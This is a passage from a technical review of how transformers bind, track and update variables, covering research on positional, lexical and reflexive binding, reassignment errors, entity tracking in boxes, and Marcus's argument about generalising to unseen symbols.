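They copied the state at the last token from the second prompt into the first, at a layer where the model had gathered the information for finding the answer but had not yet retrieved it. The model's answer then depends on what the copied state contains:

| If the copied state contains | Answer to prompt 1 |
|---|---|
| "Second pair" (positional) | Rome |
| "Alice" (lexical) | Paris |
| A pointer to Oslo (reflexive) | Oslo |
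| Nothing that affects retrieval | Lima |

The answer *Oslo* is ambiguous, because the copied state might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word that did not appear in the first. The model did not give this word, as expected if the state held a pointer, which would have nothing to point to in the first prompt. When they copied the state from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did give the missing word, so it was able to produce words absent from its context.

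### Why position is not enough for long lists

The researchers tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. Each group had two or three items, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the positional signal was imprecise there.

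Earlier studies could hardly have detected this because they used lists of two or three pairs, which have at most one pair in the middle. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20, the first and last groups remained easy to locate, while the states of the middle groups overlapped more and more.

The other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, identify one group without also picking out its neighbours, and they matter most in the middle of the list. The model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer is the last item in its group, as in "Where does Bob live?", and mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer is the first item.

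Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ is larger when i_P is near the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the group named inside it and 0 for all others, and the last two weights vary with that group's position. The researchers fitted the formula to the behaviour of Gemma-2 2B, averaged over 150 patches for each combination of the three positions, and tested it on held-out combinations.

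They scored the predicted probabilities from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical to the model's. The table gives the scores for questions about the first, second and third item in a group:

| Prediction | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

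The combined formula predicts average behaviour very well. However, much of its improvement over exact position comes from allowing the position to be approximate, so the comparison overstates what the two new mechanisms contribute. Exact position does worse than treating all groups as equally likely because it rules out every group but one. The formula also describes behaviour on prompts built to make the mechanisms disagree. In tests where the positional mechanism agreed with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently chose the group that both pointed to.

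Longer texts weaken the signals. When filler sentences totalling 10,000 tokens were added between the groups, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism had less influence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Indexes, names and roles

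All three mechanisms connect values that first appear in the prompt, and they let the model use one item to retrieve another. They differ in how independent the retrieval method is of the item retrieved, and that independence was the first mark of variable binding.

The positional mechanism does best on this point because its index contains neither the name nor the city. But in a long list, the index is reliable only near the beginning and end, whereas a computer's memory addresses stay distinct no matter how many there are.

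Of the three mechanisms, the lexical one is most like looking up x in a program that contains x = 5. The model uses the name *Bob* to retrieve the city paired with it, whichever city that is. But *Bob* is a particular name, not an abstract role, so this mechanism alone is not enough for a rule about all residents.

A reflexive pointer depends on the content it leads to. In the example, the copied pointer comes from a prompt with *Oslo* in the second line, but it finds *Oslo* in the third line of the other prompt, so it must identify *Oslo* by something tied to the word itself. The model has to follow it to get an answer, as with any pointer, but its name and content can't be changed independently, as they can in a program.

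A role such as "place of residence" has to stay the same for different people. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, looked for one in texts that state several facts about each person. For example, a text might give these birthplaces and homes:

| | Born in | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Lima | Paris |
| Bob | Oslo | Rome |

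In the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the state at each city encoded both its row and its column along different directions, so the states formed a rough grid. To make the models use the columns, the researchers asked analogy questions such as "Alice is to Paris as Bob is to what?" To answer, the model has to take the column from *Paris* and the row from *Bob*. Shifting the column index at *Paris* lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of Bob's city in the next column. Disturbing the states along the grid directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them equally in random directions had little effect.

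The column could still have recorded only where each fact came in the list about a person. To test this, the researchers changed the order of the facts about the second and third people but left the first person's alone. The grid stayed largely intact, with each city still in the column for its relation. Columns were also more alike for relations with similar meanings, such as working as an editor and serving as one, than for relations such as working as an editor and hating to be one.

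A column is therefore much closer to a role than an order number is. It applies to every person in the text, whatever the city, and it stays with the same relation when the order changes. It is still partly an index, because its number comes from the order in which the text introduces the relations. The grid also shifts between subject areas, so a map fitted to texts about one subject needs adjusting before it works on texts about another. The texts were artificial, and Dai and colleagues do not explain how models choose which entities to number or how they build the grid.

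### When the model gives the wrong answer

If a prompt says Bob lives in Rome and a model answers Paris, the model may have failed to bind *Bob* to *Rome*, or it may have recorded the binding and failed to retrieve it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to distinguish these errors in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt assigned a one-word task to each of eight entities, continued with 64 random tokens, and ended with a question about one entity's task. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 98%.

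The researchers trained a linear probe to read the correct task from the model's state at the end of the question, and tested it on prompts not used in training. On prompts that the model got wrong, the probe's median accuracy across models was 29%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt. Its accuracy reached 65% for OPT-1.3B. Two of the most accurate models made too few errors for the probe's accuracy on them to be measured.

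A probe could beat chance by picking out the most recent task, without reading any binding. To rule this out, the researchers kept the eight pairs fixed and asked about each entity in turn. The probe's answers changed with the question, and its accuracy averaged 37 percentage points above chance.

When the probe succeeds for this reason, the model must have recorded the binding and carried some of that information to the question, so the error lies in retrieval or in the choice of an answer. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the model might never have formed the binding, might have left it at the original pair, or might have stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The median of 29% also includes lucky guesses. If the probe guessed at random whenever it found nothing, it actually detected the binding in about 19% of errors, assuming it guessed among the eight tasks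 in the prompt, or 26%, assuming it guessed among all 25 tasks in the experiment. Retrieval failures therefore occur in many of these models, but their share of all errors is unknown.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger signal in a related experiment. The prompts assigned words to two keys and asked for the first key's word. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time. When it wrongly named another candidate word, a probe identified the right one in 74% of cases, compared with about 2% for guessing among some 50 candidates. But the prompts asked about the first key, so the probe could have learned to read the first word regardless of the question.

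With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 prompts right. When Karim and colleagues restated the correct binding every 128 tokens, it got 399 right. This shows that the model can do the task over short distances, but not which step fails over long ones, because each restatement also gives the model another chance to form the binding.

A successful probe does not show where information was lost, or whether it was lost at all. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a model always gives *Paris* a score of 0, and gives *Rome* a score of −1 when Rome is correct and −2 when it is not. The model always answers *Paris*, but the score for *Rome* always indicates the right answer, so the information has reached the output without changing the choice.

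A probe of the final state was compared with one that read only the scores of the candidate answers. On 193 errors by a fully trained Pythia-1.4B, the state probe showed no detectable advantage. The correct answer had the second-highest score in 43 of these errors. With only 20 training examples for each answer, the comparison is too small to exclude a loss of information. The result is consistent with competition between several signals, in which a correct but weak signal can lose to a neighbouring pair.

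Strengthening the signal often corrects the answer. In prompts with six pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues shifted the model's state away from its own answer and towards the probe's whenever the two differed. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, and in Pythia-1.4B from 32% to 75%. The shift corrected 67% of that model's errors, compared with 8% for a random shift of the same size. So later layers can use the information once it is strong enough, although the unaltered model may not use the same direction. The method also made some correct answers wrong, because the probe makes mistakes too.

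Disagreement between the probe and the model can also help detect errors. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than the gap between the model's two highest scores, a measure of the model's confidence. But it had no clear advantage over a measure of how widely the model spread its probability among the possible answers, which requires no access to the model's internal states.

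## Can a transformer follow chains of variables and reassign them?

In the experiments on people and cities, each binding points directly to a value and lasts for the whole text. In a program, a variable can also take its value from another variable, as in y = x, and a later line can give it a new value. A transformer can learn to follow chains of variables almost perfectly. Reassignment is harder, because attention keeps the old value alongside the new one.

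### Learning to follow a chain

Wu and colleagues trained their 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs, each with 16 assignments and a final query. The variables are letters and the values are single digits. Answering the query takes one to four steps, each of which looks up one assignment. The programs also contain distractor chains, which either are unrelated to the queried variable or branch off from its chain. In early versions with fewer distractors or shorter chains, models learned shortcuts, such as giving the value at the end of the longest chain, so the final programs contain several long chains.

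This shorter program has the same form:

```
1  d = 2
2  e = d
3  a = 1
4  b = a
5  f = e
6  c = b
7  # c:
```

The last line asks for the value of c, which is three steps away:

| Line | What to look up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | d is 2 |
| 2 | d, on line 1 | e is 2 |
| 3 | nothing | a is 1 |
| 4 | a, on line 3 | b is 1 |
| 5 | e, on line 2 | f is 2 |
| 6 | b, on line 4 | c is 1 |
| 7 | c, on line 6 | the answer is 1 |

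A transformer processes all of these lines in parallel, layer by layer, rather than running them in order as a computer does. Attention can copy the 1 from line 3 to line 4 in a single layer, but it can copy the 1 from line 4 to line 6 only in a later layer, once line 4 has it.

The model learned the task in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, its accuracy was about 12%, because it had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until at least step 14,000. In this phase, the model mostly gave the number on the first line, or the number on the second line if there was one. It was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. Giving the first line's number often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program, but in the example above it gives the wrong answer, 2.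 In the last phase, from about step 34,000, accuracy rose to 99% and then passed 99.9%.

Six training runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. Withholding 10% of the variable-number combinations from training barely changed the result, so the model had not simply memorised pairs.

### How the value moves through the program

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to trace the value. In the example, they would run a version of the program with a = 7 on line 3, then copy the model's state at one token and layer from that run into the original run. If the answer changes from 1 to 7, that state was carrying the number.

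When the shortcuts could not give the answer, the number usually moved along the chain. In the example, it would go from the 1 on line 3 to the *a* on line 4, then to the *b* on line 6, and then to the query. Most of this movement happened in layers 6 to 9. Different heads were mainly responsible for different steps, but one head in layer 8 contributed to both the second and third steps. This suggests that the model represents bindings similarly at each step, so it can reuse the same head.

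The state at the right-hand token of a line also encodes the variable on the left. At the end of b = a, it holds both the name *b* and the number 1, in different directions. The researchers' interventions succeeded 92% of the time when they exchanged only the directions for the number, and 87% when they exchanged only those for the name. A later line can therefore match the name and retrieve the number, as with a pointer. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes such a match in a small transformer that looks up variables and adds their values. The attention score in the model's second layer is highest when the two variable names are the same.

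Wu and colleagues call the residual stream an addressable memory, but no single state in it holds a table of all the variables. At the ends of lines, a linear probe recovered a variable's value at most 31% of the time, and the values of all the variables at most 9% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model tracks only the bindings needed for the answer, but it more likely stores each line's binding at that line and selects among them when it reaches the query. The query comes last, and later tokens cannot affect the states of earlier ones. When the model processes e = d, its input doesn't show whether the query will be about e, so it has to treat lines on the chain and distractor lines alike.

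### What remains of the shortcuts

The first-line shortcut survived to the end of training. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has several steps, the first layers move the number to the end of the query without passing it along the chain. Patching that early-layer state still changed the answer in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1. The general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the answer is elsewhere. The model used the second-line shortcut only early in training.

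The model therefore reaches 99.9% accuracy by combining a general mechanism with a shortcut that depends on program length. In tests on programs of 2 to 25 lines, it remained accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines.

The model also followed chains of up to 13 steps with high accuracy, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. No training chain had more than four steps, so this is good evidence that it learned a general rule. But if these programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-step chain left only three other lines, so the model had few wrong numbers to choose from. The patching results don't explain how the model follows such long chains. Moving the value one step per layer between layers 6 and 9 would not cover 13 steps, and in four-step programs the signal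 already disappears after the second line of the chain. The model might combine steps, for instance by working out that c comes from a before it has the value of a, but the experiments do not test this.

Training on ordinary text does not reliably teach a transformer to follow chains of variables. *Muir* (2026) reports a test with five variables linked in a chain. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, a transformer with 1.34 billion parameters recalled 9.9% of the variables, compared with 47.7% for GDN-2, a recurrent model of the same size. In texts of about 4,000 tokens, the transformer recalled 21.5% and GDN-2 recalled 10.5%. Neither model was consistently better, and both were far less accurate than the much smaller model trained only on chains.

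### Why reassignment is a problem for attention

Wu and colleagues do not report a test in which a variable receives a second value. Suppose that a program contains these lines:

```
x = 5
x = 8
```

Suppose the first line of a program sets x to 5 and the second sets it to 8. In an ordinary computer, the second line replaces the 5 with an 8. In a transformer, each new token adds a key and a value to a store called the KV cache, and nothing removes the earlier ones. The model can't mark the 5 as outdated, because it had already computed the first line's states before the second line arrived. A later query for x can therefore match both lines. To answer 8, the model must give the latest match a higher score, or use information from later tokens to suppress the old value or redirect the search.

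Attention could be designed to overwrite old values. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) restricts queries and keys to lists of 1s and −1s and lets a query retrieve a value only from an identical key. If a new key is the same as an old one, the new value replaces the old value. A head whose keys encoded only variable names would then always return 8. But exact matching is hard to train. Brösamle's language models, with up to 834 million parameters, predicted text about as well as standard transformers around half their size and were worse at recalling information over long distances.

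With standard attention, the old values compete with the current one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analyse a simplified one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current value has score s_c and the k old values have scores s₁, …, s_k, the odds of choosing the current value over any old one are

exp(s_c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

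For example, suppose the current value scores 2 points more than each old value. With one old value, the model selects the current value 88% of the time. With eight old values, this falls to 48%, and with 64 it falls to 10%, although the current value's score has not changed. To stay at 88% with 64 old values, the current value would need a lead of about 6.2 points.

Position also does not guarantee that the latest value scores highest. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so a score can rise and fall with distance. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single rotation that repeats every ten tokens. If the current value is one token back and the old value is five tokens back, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. If both are five tokens further back, the odds are reversed. Real heads combine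 many rotations and can learn to prefer recent tokens, but the encoding alone does not ensure that they will.

This account predicts that wrong answers will usually be old values of the right variable, and that errors will increase with the number of old values even if the text stays the same length. It also predicts that the current value will still be present in the model's states even when the model answers with an old one.

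### Answers that return an old value

Guo and colleagues tested the first two predictions with texts that reassign one variable several times among unrelated lines. This was the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Length of text | 2 old values | 8 old values |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lines | 91% | 51% |
| 40 lines | 85% | 45% |
| 80 lines | 70% | 38% |

Without reassignment, the model was nearly perfect at the same lengths. With reassignment, 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. When there were eight old values, the model gave the most recent one in 44% of these errors, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choice. It never gave the first value. The model therefore favours recent assignments, but not precisely enough to always pick the last one.

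Larger models handle more reassignments before they fail in the same way. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o gave an old value in 7 of 50 texts, Qwen2.5-72B in 11 and Llama-3.1-70B in 16. All three answered every text of the same length without reassignment correctly.

To test the third prediction, the researchers used 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or learning styles. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference in 589 of them and Llama-3.1-8B in 634. On these errors, a linear probe of the model's final state gave the current preference an average probability of 85% for Qwen and 82% for Llama. With shuffled labels, the figure was at most 6.4%.

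Some of these dialogues mention the old preference again near the end, which a reader could take as a change of mind. Guo and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the later mention explicitly called the old preference an earlier choice. Qwen gave the old preference 14.8% of the time when this mention was far from the question and 36.7% of the time when it was near. So even saying that a value is out of date can make the model more likely to choose it, as expected if each mention adds another match. GPT-4o never gave the old preference in this test.

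To find out whether the old matches cause the errors, the researchers compared texts that Qwen got wrong with versions in which the earlier lines assigned the same values to other variables. They copied the keys of those earlier lines from the altered versions into the failed runs. This closed 49% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, measured by how strongly the model preferred the current value to the old one. Copying the key of the current assignment instead weakened the preference for the current value.

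In five models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, the researchers also raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones, by an amount adjusted to each text. Accuracy rose from 5–47% to 81–95%. A fixed adjustment hardly helped Qwen2.5-14B. A separate program had to identify the current value first, so the experiment tests the cause of the errors more than it offers a general solution.

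The evidence that old values draw too much attention is stronger for Qwen2.5-7B than for Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on right ones. In Llama, the difference was only 1 point and could have been due to chance.

A test in *Muir* is also consistent with the account. Each text gave one key four values, and the models had to recall all of them. In the shorter texts, the transformer recalled the latest value least often, 66% of the time, compared with 85% to 87% for the other three values. GDN-2 recalled the latest value best, 74% of the time. A recurrent model updates a running memory with each new token, which can give the last value an advantage. But because the task required all four values, favouring the latest would not have helped the transformer.

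### Putting objects in and taking them out

Natural-language updates can also add or remove something without naming a complete new value. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts about seven boxes, such as this shortened example:

```
The peach is in Box 1, the jar is in Box 2, ...
Put the watch into Box 1.
Remove the jar from Box 2.
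Box 1 contains the
```

The correct continuation names the peach and the watch. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B listed exactly the right contents 91% of the time after one change to the box in question, and 57% of the time after seven. The corresponding figures for CodeLlama-13B were 16% and 7%. The researchers studied the mechanisms mainly in CodeLlama, using texts with a single change. On these texts, the first object it named was correct 91% of the time after a *Put* and 84% after a *Remove*.

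Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant sentences in parallel once the question names a box. The models did not seem to update a list of contents as they read. At the last token of the question, probes could detect whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of each mentioned object, regardless of which box the question named, stayed below 30%. If the models applied the changes one after another, the contents before the latest change would become readable in earlier layers than the final contents, but they did not.

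The model handles *Put* much like an ordinary binding. It links the new object to its box and later finds the object through a positional code, similar to the order numbers in lists of people and cities. The heads that handle the initial descriptions are partly different from those that handle the *Put* sentences, but both groups pass on the position in the same directions of the residual stream.

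*Remove* needs another mechanism, because the earlier sentence still connects the jar with Box 2. The model adds a tag to the state at *jar* in the *Remove* sentence, making the jar a less likely answer. When Tang and colleagues erased this tag, the model often named the jar again. Probes also detected information about the removal at the box number, but erasing it there had no such effect. The tag the model uses therefore marks the jar as removed without recording which box it came from.

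In the original texts, each object is in only one box, so a tag of this kind gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail. The percentages are how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is not in the named box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
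| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object returns | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The instruction in the first situation makes no sense as written, and a person might also conclude that the hat is gone. The example with two pills is a fairer test because only one answer is reasonable. Erasing the tag at a single layer corrected 73% of CodeLlama's errors in that situation and 74% of Llama's. It corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's errors when the object returned, where the model also has to detect that the *Put* came after the *Remove*. A removal tag does not record that order. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed in that case, so it must have some way of using the order.

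### Swapping two values

A swap changes two bindings without naming either value:

```
The rabbit is in Box R, the sock in Box S and the toy in Box T.
Boxes R and S exchange their contents.
What is in Box R now?
```

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, compare two ways the model could reach the answer, *sock*. It could build a complete new set of bindings after the swap. Or it could keep the original bindings, in which R and *rabbit* share binding ID 0 and S and *sock* share ID 1, and apply the swap only when the question arrives. It would then look up R's original ID, 0, use the swap to change it to 1, and retrieve the object with ID 1.

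Patching supports the second account. Information about *sock* went directly from its original mention to the answer, without passing through a new state for Box R. Copying the state immediately after the swap sentence affected only the answer about one box. Copying the state at the end of the question had a stronger effect and affected the answers about all three boxes.

The researchers then looked for a small set of heads that could do the task while they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages:

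| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with selected heads | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 100% | 89% | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 100% | 91% | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 71% | 71% | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99% | 84% | 40 of 1,024 |

Random sets of the same size reached 34% to 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three objects. In Gemma-2 9B, changing the binding ID in the queries of the heads that select the location switched the most attended ID in 47% of cases. Changing it in both the queries and the matching keys switched it in only 12%, compared with 6% for a random change. This would be expected if the heads compare the ID in the query with the ID in the key. In the Llama models, changing the queries had little effect, and changing both the queries and the keys did not restore the original attention. Those models may redirect the search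 differently. The experiments covered only one relevant swap at a time, so they do not show how the models would combine several.

The states at the swap sentence may contain more information than the models use. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, examined the keys and values that an update line leaves in the cache. In one test, a program gave four variables their values and then set a = b + 1. They replaced the keys and values of that last line with those from a program containing a = c + 1. Llama-3.1-8B then answered with the value of c plus one in 64% of cases, up from 1% before the replacement. The model was using the update line to select which earlier line to read.

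In another test, Wu and Shomali hid the sentences about the initial contents of the boxes, so that only the swap sentence was visible when the models reached the question. Three unmodified models answered at most 6% of these questions correctly. After they trained small additional weights that changed how the models read the cache but not what was in it, accuracy was between 75% and 100%. The cached swap sentence therefore contains enough information to work out the new contents, but the original models rarely use it to do so. Wu and Shomali caution that the added weights might compute the answer from this information instead of reading a finished result.

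### What written-out reasoning changes

When a model writes down an intermediate result, later tokens can attend to it directly. This could help with updates, because the current value then appears again near the question. In probes by Tang and colleagues, the box numbers carried weaker information about removals as the number of operations grew. They suggest that written reasoning may also help by dividing a long history into shorter stretches, but they did not test this.

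Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B did better on the 80-line texts when they asked it to identify the latest assignment in one sentence before answering. Allowing a longer answer without asking for reasoning had no effect. In all the remaining errors, the model gave an old value.

A single sentence of reasoning did not help GPT-4o when there were 256 old values. It gave an old value in 32 of 36 texts with the sentence and in 31 or 32 without it. To write the sentence, the model still has to find the latest assignment among all the others. Among models that reason at greater length, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34. These models also differ from GPT-4o in other ways, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

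Long reasoning was less reliable when each update depended on the ones before it. In another test, the models read a log of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files among 16 slots, then had to say what was in one slot at the end, without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly for 9 of the 40 logs. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 18, wrong on 13, and reached its output limit on the other 9. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

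Guo and colleagues point out that all 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence that old values drew the model's attention, because after hundreds of moves nearly every item will have been in every slot. One of Opus's written traces suggests a simpler cause. In it, the model worked backwards from the end of the log and got 210 moves right, then misread the order of the slots in one operation and followed the wrong item from there.

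## Do learned role patterns carry over to symbols never seen in training?

The experiments on language models used names, boxes and variables that had all occurred in the models' training, even when the texts combined them in new ways. A rule over variables should also apply to symbols that never occurred in training. In the 1990s, Marcus argued that standard neural networks cannot learn such a rule. For transformers, success depends largely on whether the network only has to compare the new symbol with others or also has to produce it as the answer.

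### Marcus's argument

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, imagines a person who has heard "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Asked to complete "a blicket is a", the person says "blicket", although the word is new. The argument that the networks of the time could not do the same has four steps:

1. People extend some relations to any item. Copying is one of them, and because every new input needs a new output, remembering old answers doesn't help.
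2. The networks had a separate input unit and a separate output unit for each word. A new word therefore involves units that were off throughout training.
3. Training adjusts each unit's connections separately, so what the network learns about *rose* and *tulip* doesn't reach the units for *blicket*.
4. The network therefore can't learn a rule that covers all words. Training it on 999 words would still leave it unable to complete the sentence for the thousandth.

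The third step follows from the equations of backpropagation, the standard training method. The connection from unit i to output unit j changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = η · aᵢ · (tⱼ − oⱼ) · oⱼ(1 − oⱼ)

where η sets the speed of learning, aᵢ is the activity of unit i, tⱼ is the correct output and oⱼ is the actual one. The input unit for *blicket* has an activity of 0 in every training example, so its connections don't change. The connections into the output unit for *blicket* do change, but only in response to that unit's own errors. Since *blicket* is never the right answer in training, every example pushes the unit towards staying off.

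In simulations, a recurrent network trained on the rose and tulip sentences never answered *blicket*. In some runs it activated *rose* or *tulip*, and in others it activated no word strongly. Marcus also tried training the network beforehand on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket", but this made no difference. A network of this kind therefore has to learn each relation separately for every word, even words it has already processed in other sentences.

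Such networks can appear to generalise when they rely on similarity. After training on sentences in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan, a network given "John blickets" predicted both *Mary* and *Susan*. Marcus then trained it on "John blickets Susan", and it predicted *Mary* less strongly. A person who heard that sentence would not conclude that John is less able to blicket Mary.

Weights suitable for copying exist, so the argument is about whether training can find them. It also depends on the third step, which only partly applies to a transformer. Training cannot adapt an unseen token's embedding to the token's use. But all tokens share the same query, key and value matrices, so weights learned from *rose* could also work for *blicket*.

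### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, investigated this possibility with template tasks. A template is a string with wildcards in some places, written here as Greek letters. Replacing the wildcards with tokens produces an example. These two templates have numbers as labels:

```
α = 1; β = -1; print(α)   → +1
α = 1; β = -1; print(β)   → -1
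```

Different wildcards must take different tokens, and none may take a token that appears in the template. The template ααβST therefore matches QQRST but not QQQST. In one template task, a network trains on programs with one set of variable names and then has to label programs with entirely different names. Telling ABA from ABB is also a template task, with the templates αβα and αββ.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks, including the feedforward networks Marcus discussed, fail on unseen symbols no matter how much data they train on. Suppose the task is to label pairs of identical tokens +1 and pairs of different tokens −1, and that C and D never occur in training. The network has a separate input for each token in each position. CC switches on the inputs "C first" and "C second", while CD switches on "C first" and "D second". The inputs "C second" and "D second"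 were both off throughout training, so only their random starting weights distinguish them. On average over many random starts, the network must therefore give CC and CD the same output.

If the average output is the same for a pair labeled +1 and a pair labeled −1, it is at least 1 away from one of the labels. The squared error on that pair therefore averages 1 or more, which is no better than always answering 0.

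The proof applies when all the layers are trained, and it supports Marcus's argument in the case where tokens have separate input units. It is consistent with the earlier finding that feedforward networks can learn equality for new vectors, because those vectors used the same input units as the training items. Fully connected networks can also succeed on new arrangements of familiar tokens.

### When the answer is a number

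For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove the opposite result for every template task with number labels, as long as no string matches two templates. If x is a string that matches template z, the error satisfies

|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here f̂(x) is the network's output, f*(z) is the correct label, n is the number of training examples and ρ is the diversity of the data. The constants C and c depend on the task and the network's settings. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). It applies to every matching string, including strings made entirely of unseen tokens.

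ρ is 1 divided by the largest share of any one template's examples in which the same token fills a wildcard. If two wildcards draw evenly on ten names, each name appears in a fifth of the examples, so ρ is 5 and √(1/ρ) is about 0.45. With 1,000 names, ρ is 500 and √(1/ρ) is about 0.045. Adding more examples with the same ten names reduces only the first term, which comes from random errors in the labels. The network can fit the labels partly through the names when many examples share a name, but with many names, most examples of a template have only the pattern in common.

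In the proof, the trained network's answer is a weighted combination of the training labels, and the weights depend on how similar the new string is to each training string. In a fully connected network, this similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same token in both strings. CC and CD share no tokens with AA, BB or AB, so each is equally similar to all three.

In a transformer, similarity also depends on each string's relation matrix, which stays the same when the tokens change. Suppose that, for pairs with no tokens in common, the similarity is 0.7 between two "same" pairs (such as CC and AA), 0.6 between two "different" pairs, and 0.5 between a "same" pair and a "different" pair. CC is then more similar to the training pairs labelled +1, and CD is more similar to those labelled −1. The network can use these differences to label each new pair correctly.

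Even before training, attention makes the relation matrix, which records which positions hold the same token, available to the model. A head with random weights tends to give similar scores to two positions that hold the same token and unrelated scores to positions that hold different ones, so its output depends partly on which positions match. Across a very large number of heads, the effects of particular tokens average out and the pattern of matches remains.

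The theorem depends on this averaging. It applies to a single-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the last set of weights is trained and everything else, including the attention heads, stays at its random starting values. In an experiment, training only the last layer produced correct answers for unseen symbols, but it took more examples and more passes through the data than training the whole network.

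Ordinary two-layer transformers also improved on new variable names as the number of training examples grew. But Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that the two-program task above required very many examples for such a simple rule. They also chose the learning rate and stopping point by performance on symbols absent from training, so training without this check might do worse.

### When the answer is the new symbol

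Completing an ABA pattern requires the network to output a token, and so does this template task:

```
α = "γ"; β = "δ"; print(α)   → γ
```

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove a negative result for the simplest such task, repeating a single token. The model trains on pairs such as A → A, B → B and C → C, and is tested on D → D. Because the input has only one token, softmax gives it all the attention, and matching has no effect. Copying therefore depends on the product of the value and output matrices, W_O W_V, which must pass the token's embedding through unchanged.

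Suppose the embeddings of A, B, C and D are one-hot vectors of four numbers. Training on the first three tokens might change the product from zeros to this:

```
1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0
```

Multiplying this table by the embedding of A, B or C returns the same embedding, but multiplying it by the embedding of D returns only zeros. As a tensor product representation, the table stores the pairs A–A, B–B and C–C, so D matches none of its keys. This is Marcus's problem again, since what the network learned from three tokens doesn't carry over to the fourth.

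Small embeddings can avoid the problem. If the vectors had only three numbers, the table would be just the upper-left three rows and columns, and it would copy any vector, including the embedding of D. Larger embeddings leave more directions that the training tokens don't cover. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that as the embeddings grow, early training stops reducing the error on an unseen token, even while it reduces the error on training tokens. The proof covers only this early stage, but in their experiments fully trained networks also copied unseen tokens less well as the embeddings grew.

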